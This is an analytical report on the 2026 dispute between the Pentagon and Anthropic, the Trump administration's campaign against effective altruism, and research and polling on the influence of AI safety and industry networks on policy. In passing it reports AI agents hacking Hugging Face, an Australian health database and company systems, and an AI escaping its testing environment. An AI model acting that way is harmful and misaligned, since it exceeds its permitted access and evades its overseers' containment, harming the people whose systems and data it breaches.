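In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic the contract that Amodei cited. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting a later court opinion, explains that Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

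Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio that August. He gave his account to Pirate Wires (2026), a publication whose founder works at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Michael said he found 25 pages of restrictions, including one on using Claude to plan missile or bomb attacks, and asked for permission to use it for any lawful purpose. In the talks he described emergencies in which a human would be too slow, such as a drone swarm attacking a base at night or a missile barrage that left 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic's negotiators agreed to exceptions and told him to call whenever he needed another. Anthropic called that "patently false".

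Michael had a reasonable point that nobody can foresee every emergency in an organisation of three million people, and that an officer can't phone a supplier during an attack. But a promise to obey the law doesn't address Amodei's worry that the government could legally buy data about citizens and use AI to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most of them. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit that. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, namely that the technology was not yet reliable enough.

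Michael said the breaking point came after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that involved Palantir, which uses Claude. He alleged that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used Claude and implied that Anthropic might withdraw it. Anthropic denies this as well.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
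| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that he will label the company a supply-chain risk; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon agreement |
| 3–6 March | Hegseth makes the label formal, and the department orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
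| 26 March | A federal judge in San Francisco blocks the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second version of the label |
| 25 September | The same appeals court upholds that version, 2–1 |

The courts could reach different results because the government used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco considered a designation under a military procurement statute. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her finding that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make a company a potential saboteur (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and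 choose another supplier, provided it followed the law (Lin, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington considered a designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but declined to suspend the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September it upheld the label, with two of the three judges finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed the kind of security risk the law covers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was weighing its options. The ruling concerned a different law and did not overturn Lin's finding of retaliation.

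### When the Pentagon first blamed the movement

Hegseth seems to have been the first official to bring EA into the contract dispute. In his post of 27 February, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission. He also mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". *Department of War*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the post in full. Forlini lists the "sanctimonious rhetoric" remark among the administration's recent attacks on the movement, although Hegseth wrote it nearly seven months before the rest.

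Michael made a less personal version of the argument. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out principles for its behaviour. Michael told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the military's supply chain because Anthropic had built in a different "policy preference", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He said the label was not a punishment. But a supplier's values are an odd reason to use a measure that normally targets foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company subject to it.

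Effective altruism is a poor explanation for the contract terms. Many civil libertarians object to mass surveillance, and many people with no interest in effective altruism worry about weapons that choose their own targets. The surveillance clause protected only Americans, whereas effective altruists generally hold that a person's nationality shouldn't affect how much they matter. A commenter on the forum who lives outside the United States noticed that the clause left out non-Americans.

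Other members were proud that Hegseth had named them. One warned that the movement already had a public relations problem with half of American politics and was making it worse. Another concluded from OpenAI's agreement that a cautious company may achieve little by staying at the frontier and setting an example if competitors will take the work it turns down.

### September 2026, day by day

The September attacks began after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His warnings spread quickly through Washington around 9 September. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 11 September the hosts of *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an organised "doomer" campaign.

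On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, like the one from OpenAI that had attacked Hugging Face in July, might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call for a slowdown. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that no competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". Both men run rivals of Anthropic, so their support made it harder to dismiss the proposal as Anthropic's attempt to hold back competitors.

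In Ireland on Sunday 13 September, Trump described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. The next day technology shares fell, with Nvidia down 3.4%, and Trump posted repeatedly. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that in another post he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and said the same of the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

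Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because the company would profit from it. The two men's explanations of Anthropic's behaviour were incompatible, because the same rules can't both enrich the company and ruin it.

At about 12:30 that afternoon in Washington, a Pentagon account on X posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". The account belongs to the office of Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who had negotiated with Anthropic. Later that day it shared his Fox News interview, in which he blamed calls for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology" he called "pretty dystopian". The slogan appeared two days after Amodei's essay, in the middle of Trump's posts on the subject, though Gyauch-Lewis describes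 it as seemingly unprompted.

A couple of hours after the slogan appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. Huang, whose company sells the chips that a slowdown would affect, was more careful. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's courage and said companies should slow down if they felt out of control. He also called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

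By Tuesday Vice President J. D. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. On Thursday 17 September Semafor revealed more about the administration's "pro-AI meme campaign". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) summed it up as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. That Saturday Trump promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and announced a new "AI Force".

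### The leaked memo

The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Axios obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. The memo is evidence of what one ally wanted the White House to believe, but it is not an official finding, and Trump may not have read it.

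It placed Amodei at the movement's founding and named him and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the [EA] network". That is wrong about the movement's origins, since Ord and MacAskill founded it. Amodei did advise Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, so he was closer to the movement than his recent interviews suggest, but nothing on the public record shows that he was a founder.

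The author called the family's connections "the Anthropic knot". The connections are real, but they don't show that the movement controls the company. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes Moskovitz as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Axios's description of Open Philanthropy as "dedicated to AI safety" is too narrow, since it also funded work on global health and farm animals.

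The claim that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" is about half right. EA donors funded many of the researchers, fellowships and advocacy groups that brought worries about AI doom to Washington. But those worries did not start with EA, since Yudkowsky's warnings are older than the movement, and Hinton and Bengio reached theirs without its help. By September, the attack on Hugging Face had also given people a reason to worry that had nothing to do with donor funding.

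The memo's most quotable line accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Its author added that the current agenda put "possible machine minds over Americans". Each phrase exaggerates something real:

- **Foreigners:** Effective altruists give mostly to poor countries because a donation saves more lives there. They count foreigners equally, which is different from counting them more.
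- **Shrimp:** Some members study whether shrimp can suffer and want to treat them better. The movement has no doctrine that ranks shrimp above people.
- **Future people:** Longtermists do give great weight to people not yet born, and some of their arguments would justify large sacrifices today. Many effective altruists are not longtermists.
- **Machine minds:** Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems could one day deserve moral consideration. Considering their interests is different from placing them above Americans'.

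The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but does not directly tie any of them to Amodei. It mentions Bankman-Fried too, though his fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Officials had other reasons to dislike Amodei. One told Axios that months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for him. Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. This suggests that the hostility predated the memo, which supplied arguments for it.

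### Anthropic keeps its distance

Anthropic has mostly replied by denying that the label fits. Dario and Daniela Amodei have rejected it in interviews, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". These statements don't answer the attack on the movement's ideas, and they imply that the association is embarrassing.

Peter Singer had no such reason to be careful. The philosopher's argument that people should save distant strangers as readily as a child drowning in front of them helped inspire the movement. In October he published a defence, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). His best evidence is that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell have, he writes, directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life. The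 estimate comes from people who recommend the charities, but it is a strong reply to the line about shrimp and families. Singer contrasts this giving with Trump's cuts to foreign aid, which he blames for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

On AI, Singer argues that the movement warned a decade ago that machines might not follow their makers' wishes, and that recent hacks by AI agents have proved it right. The hacks support that warning, but they fall far short of human extinction. Singer also says he is not a doomer. He credits effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. The memo's author alleged something similar, but saw as sinister the influence that Singer admires.

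His comparison of popularity is weaker. He contrasts Trump's poor approval rating with majority support for EA among people who know its tenets, but those people are a small and unusual group, while nearly every American has an opinion of Trump.

Left-wing critics refused to take either side. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, calls the administration's story a conspiracy theory but thinks EA's excesses are far worse than its fear of AI. He attributes Trump's anger to the fall in chip companies' shares that Amodei's essay had caused. Gyauch-Lewis jokes that the feud makes sense because the administration is hostile to both effectiveness and altruism. Neither critic's rejection of EA amounts to support for light regulation.

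Dislike of effective altruism extended well beyond Trump's supporters, and some critics had money at stake. A Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and dismissed what they say about AI safety. The donor would lose money if the movement's warnings led to strict rules.

### Why a safety accord followed so soon

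Trump signed the White House's voluntary safety accord with AI companies on 29 September, 15 days after the Pentagon's slogan. The two are more consistent than they appear, because Trump had rejected a slowdown and the accord did not impose one. In his post of 19 September, he promised not to hinder the industry and announced the AI Force, so he was already planning some form of oversight while his officials attacked the people who had asked for it. The accord is therefore unlikely to reflect a sudden change of mind.

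The administration was also divided. Mythos had already led some officials to consider overseeing models before release. According to Basu, Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI. The officials who wanted more oversight in May quite possibly still wanted it in September, after worse incidents. A White House spokesman said Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions", which is consistent with a divided administration.

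Two hosts of *All-In*, Sacks and David Friedberg, sat on Trump's science council. Washington insiders were discussing a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, for the new post of AI czar, but in October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton.

The approaching election gave the White House a reason to attack EA and seek a voluntary agreement at the same time. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. A voluntary agreement could also help prevent legislation by letting Trump claim that he had already dealt with the problem. This is plausible, but no published document records such a plan. Officials had already put aside their complaints about Anthropic once, in April, and the company was one of the six that accepted the task force's deadlines in December.

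### Did the campaign work?

Forlini reports that public worry about AI rose while the campaign ran. The rise is poor evidence of the campaign's effect because, in the same weeks, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health database. Worry might have risen faster without the posts, or more slowly if officials had ignored the warnings and given them less publicity.

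National figures could also hide opposite effects. The slogan was aimed at Trump's supporters, and it might have reassured some of them while alarming people who distrust him. Researchers could have tested this by surveying the same people before and after 14 September and asking whether they had seen the posts. Monthly polls that use a new sample each time can't separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the news.

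Officials wanted to make effective altruism toxic, but their campaign also made it better known. By October The Economist had put effective altruism on its cover as "this century's biggest idea", according to Singer, and The New Republic was describing the movement's return to the news. It is too early to know whether the hostility or the publicity will matter more, because people who first hear of an idea through an insult may reject it or become curious.

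The attacks did not unite Republican politicians against AI safety. Vance and Johnson supported Trump, but Curi and Caputo still described the issue as bipartisan ten days after the slogan. The attacks also did not prevent the accord. The measures that did Anthropic the most direct damage, the Pentagon's exclusion of the company and June's export order, had come months earlier.

People inside AI companies told Basu they feared that voters and politicians would gradually come to treat any warning about catastrophic risk as opposition to Trump. A Republican who wants stricter rules would then have reason to avoid experts with EA ties, however good their advice. The suspicions about Humans First suggest that this had begun by May, before the Pentagon posted any memes.

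## Academic studies and opinion polls

Trump's officials said a small movement had frightened the public about AI. Critics on the left say the movement's warnings help AI companies by drawing attention away from harms people already suffer. Researchers have tested parts of both claims with interviews, document counts, experiments and surveys. They know far more about the safety community and the big AI companies than about accelerationists, whom scholars have studied mostly through their ideas.

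### How the safety community spreads its ideas

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), is the closest academic look at the safety network. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of these ways: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

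They explain the process through an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. In this example, the ideas reach companies, universities and policy organisations without any lobbying, because people who hold them go to work there, much as Horizon's fellows do in Congress.

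Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out rival communities such as AI ethics, so they cannot show whether the safety community is unusually good at recruiting or unusually closed to criticism. Most academic fields and political movements also have conferences, prizes and career advice. The researchers also infer the safety community's influence partly from where its members work, which is at most evidence of access.

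The community was also active well before ChatGPT. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on safe AI, a set of principles that several thousand researchers signed after a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California, and contributions to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. But the paper covers AI researchers in general, including the AI Now Institute, which has little in common with effective altruism. It therefore can't show how much of the success was due to people worried about extinction.

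AI safety papers rarely discuss catastrophic risk, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 papers on AI ethics, all published between 2020 and 2025. About 72% of the safety papers concern three subjects: interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and training methods for alignment.

The researchers may still care about catastrophe. Someone who fears losing control of AI has good reason to study how models work, and need not mention human extinction in a technical paper. The comparison also leaves out forum posts and company reports, where the community publishes much of its work. It gives a clearer picture of the evidence safety researchers collect. About 94% of the safety papers use automated measurements, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study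 people, and 0.4%, or about nine papers, audit a system. The scarcity of audit studies matters in practice too, because Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked whether outsiders verify the field's claims. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations openly. The sample, all coded by one person, is too small for a precise estimate, but the statistical margin of error puts the true share of papers with independent checks below about 28%. Policymakers who use this research therefore often have only the researchers' word for its results.

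### Witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. She read about 15 hours of testimony and sorted statements into themes. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it in line with American values. She argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them.

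Her best example is about medicine. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.

Another of her examples doesn't support her argument. She quotes William Dally, an Nvidia executive, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have learned it from him. Both men were probably repeating a cliché. Tracing influence through language is generally difficult for this reason, because people often share an idea without one having persuaded the other.

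Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She counts ten of 16 in one place but gives the total as 21 in another, which would make the industry's share slightly under half. Her ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with some industry ties who have both called for strict regulation.

The safety network was well represented. The only witnesses at the second hearing were Bengio, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who all worry about losing control of AI. Helen Toner testified at the last. Bengio and Russell had signed the letter calling for a pause, but Blumenthal told them he didn't think one would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach argues from this that Blumenthal was unwilling to restrain companies because he believed AI was inevitable. Yet Blumenthal proposed licences for AI developers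 that same year, which would have restrained them a good deal. He seems to have accepted the witnesses' worry about AI without supporting a pause.

Leach coded the testimony alone and could not test her judgements against a colleague's. She also had no record of what the senators believed beforehand, so she can't show that the hearings changed anyone's mind.

### How companies influence policy, according to 17 interviews

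For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and funders who had observed policymaking up close, most of them in the United States. One interview was with a group, so the figures below count interviews, not people.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it as important |
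|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
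| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles or co-host events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or offer perks | 4 |
| Obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The interviewees said companies set the agenda mainly by warning of a race with China or presenting safety and innovation as opposites. A less obvious tactic is to move the argument to engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, an argument outsiders usually lose because they can't match the military's figures.

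The same staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. That complicates the usual suspicion of the Horizon fellowships, because a fellow who understands AI may well talk an office out of a strict but badly written rule.

Few interviewees shared Marc Andreessen's suspicion that large companies want heavy rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. Most were more worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. They also mostly denied that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues reserve "capture" for cases where industry influence produces a policy that harms the public. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so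 they might well have disagreed about which policies count as capture.

The counts are less objective than they look. The interviewer showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, and the team chose to study only corporate influence. They acknowledge that other interests can also influence policy, and cite work by Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community as an example.

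The low ranking of donations is also out of date. The interviews took place about 18 months before Leading the Future launched. At the time of the interviews, Andreessen Horowitz had promised to support friendly candidates, but AI super PACs had not yet spent tens of millions of dollars.

Lobbying records support the interviewees' impression that industry outnumbered other groups. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis of federal disclosures by the watchdog Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, AI companies and their allies accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023. These figures measure effort rather than influence. They count lobbyists whether or not senators took their advice, and an organisation that mostly publishes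 research may influence a bill without registering any lobbyists.

### Comments to regulators

Federal agencies must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Critics of industry worry that companies can use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials at this stage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that worry by counting the evidence that commenters cite.

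The study began with 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign letters and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664. They used language models to find the citations and sort them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Because longer letters tend to cite more, they compared organisations at equal length.

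Businesses cited relatively little, with about four citations in a comment of typical length. Civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as much, and universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles. Companies relied heavily on websites. Tran and colleagues note that this fits poorly with the industry's demand for "evidence-based" policy, and suspect that the demand is sometimes a way to delay rules.

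The finding counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical references, a tactic that had come up in only one of Wei's interviews. The finding doesn't show that companies lack influence. An official may care more about a short letter from Google than about a long one with 50 footnotes, and a company can save its best arguments for a private meeting.

About 5% of the commenters in that part of the analysis, 38 organisations, made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own publications. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions, so heavy self-citation isn't limited to industry.

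The study's categories are too broad to distinguish the two competing networks. An EA-funded nonprofit and a free-market think tank would both count as civil society, though they want opposite things. Tran and colleagues also can't say whether any citation changed a rule, since many of the requests they studied have not led to a rule.

Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that an advocacy group cited in a final rule has not necessarily changed what the rule requires. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court.

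### Studies that look for capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles published around major international AI events for 27 patterns of corporate influence and identified 249 instances. Companies most often tried to control how people talked about AI, or broke or disputed existing laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

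That justification also recurs in Andreessen's essays and Trump's speeches, so the study documents how widely the techno-libertarian argument has spread. But journalists find corporate misconduct more newsworthy than routine compliance, so the count of 249 may reflect news coverage as much as company behavior. Birhane and colleagues also looked only for capture by industry and governments. The same method, applied to safety groups, would probably find plenty of examples of agenda-setting.

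Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use technical safeguards to influence the law as well as to reduce harm. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. A company might argue that such a method protects privacy, so regulators needn't apply the usual privacy rules. Yew and Judge extend the argument to safety evaluations and alignment techniques.

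This legal analysis can show that a company could use safety work in this way, but not how often regulators give in. Both scholars belong to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded to make advanced AI safe, so suspicion of corporate "AI safety" exists inside the safety community too. The argument also fits Trump's accord, in which companies promised audits and internal safety teams without becoming subject to a new law.

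### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of existential risk is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The distraction claim can be tested by experiment, unlike most claims about the networks.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

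Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything. If people who read headlines about extinction then answer differently from people who read nothing, the headlines probably caused the difference. An ordinary survey can't show this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. The last study, in June 2024, repeated questions from the two earlier ones.

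| What people rated | Scale | First result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

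"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 points is about 7% of the scale's range, which is modest but respectable for a few paragraphs of text. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

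The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how much people thought present harms would matter. Critics of EA could fairly cite it, but it didn't recur in the larger study a month later. That study's published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

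People remained more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and considered those harms more likely, but expected both to matter about equally if they occurred.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only one version of the charge. They measured people's opinions minutes after they read some headlines, and someone who reads such stories for years might react differently. The critics are also often talking about senators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on committees, but a Senate committee that devotes its one AI hearing of the month to rogue machines can't devote it to biased hiring software, whatever the public thinks.

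*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later test of messages on 1,063 people, suggests that the safety network might do better by talking about extinction less. The researchers conclude that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to see themselves in a story about the whole species. The researchers work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, and a message that worries people in a survey may not lead them to act. Still, the result is consistent with the 2026 elections, when voters were much readier to oppose a data centre than to reward a plan for preventing extinction.

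### Effective altruists are not typical voters

Surveys of the EA community help to explain why its members needed such advice. In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left. Earlier surveys found that roughly two-thirds of the community were men, about three-quarters were white and most were under 35. Members also rank AI risk far higher among the world's problems than the public does.

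These surveys recruit largely through the movement's own newsletters, forums and groups, so they describe people willing to identify with EA. Since many members avoided the label after FTX collapsed, the surveys probably miss many of the professionals whose views matter most for policy.

The techno-libertarians have nothing similar. The informal Twitter poll in which e/acc followers split evenly between left and right had no defined population, and anybody could vote, so it can't show whether the movement was a right-wing project before 2024.

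### The same bill with 28% support or 70%

Both sides often say the public agrees with them, and they can usually find a poll on AI to support the claim. California's SB 1047 is the clearest example, because its supporters and opponents both conducted polls about it within two months of each other in 2024.

| Sponsor and date | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% |
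| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | 70% | 13% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, summer | 28% | 46% |

The AI Policy Institute favours strict regulation, and it described the bill mainly as requiring safety tests and precautions against disaster. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its question mentioned a new state agency, huge fines and the possibility that companies would leave California. The gap between 28% and 70% is far too wide to come from sampling error or a real change in opinion over a few weeks. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, so most were judging the pollster's description of it.

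Question wording makes less difference in more careful polls. In spring 2023, YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities asked a somewhat more neutral question at about the same time and still found a majority, though a smaller one, with 51% in favour and 25% against.

Even so, people can agree with a warning without worrying much about it. That year, 59% of Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. But in the organisation's other survey, about seven in ten said they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Safety advocates quote the 59%, but their opponents could cite the other figure just as accurately.

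A good test of support for regulation makes people choose between it and something else they want, as Gallup did in spring 2025. About 80% of Americans preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to beat China in AI and had no obvious reason to want that result. The poll is better evidence of public support than an advocate's poll about one bill, though it does not show whether people want the rules to include licences, audits or only published plans.

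### Did the public follow the networks?

The Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI since 2021, which makes it possible to track changes in opinion. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
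| December 2022 | 38% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% |
| Summer 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Almost all of the change came in the first half of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared then, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Pew's data can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products. Concern then stayed level for two years, even as safety groups grew and Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its spending on AI between 2024 and 2025. If money from a few EA donors had manufactured the public's distrust, as David Sacks claimed in late 2025, concern should have kept rising as they spent more. The accelerationists didn't reduce concern either, despite having an ally in the White House for the last few months of that period.

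The partisan pattern also fits poorly with the idea that people were copying effective altruists, who are mostly on the left. In 2021 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. By June 2025 half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

These polls came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems and data centres became a subject of local campaigns. Forlini reported that public worry rose that September. The break-ins, fear for jobs and anger about electricity bills are more likely causes than either network's publicity, because they affected people who had never read Yudkowsky or Andreessen.

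The networks may have had more effect on how people understood these events. When an AI system escapes its testing environment, reporters need someone to explain what that means, and safety researchers had spent years preparing an explanation. A poll on general concern would not measure this effect.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to isolate the effect of either network on a law, a veto or an executive order. Researchers have shown that companies employ most AI lobbyists, that people with EA ties move into policy jobs, and that a headline can slightly change an opinion. These findings don't show what Gavin Newsom would have done with SB 1047 if Andreessen Horowitz had not opposed it, or if Open Philanthropy had never funded the Center for AI Safety.

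There are too few cases to compare. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and the later laws were copied from the earlier ones. The two networks also tend to act on the same bills at the same time, often in response to the same news. Statistical methods work best when one factor changes and the others stay the same, which has rarely happened in AI policy since 2022.

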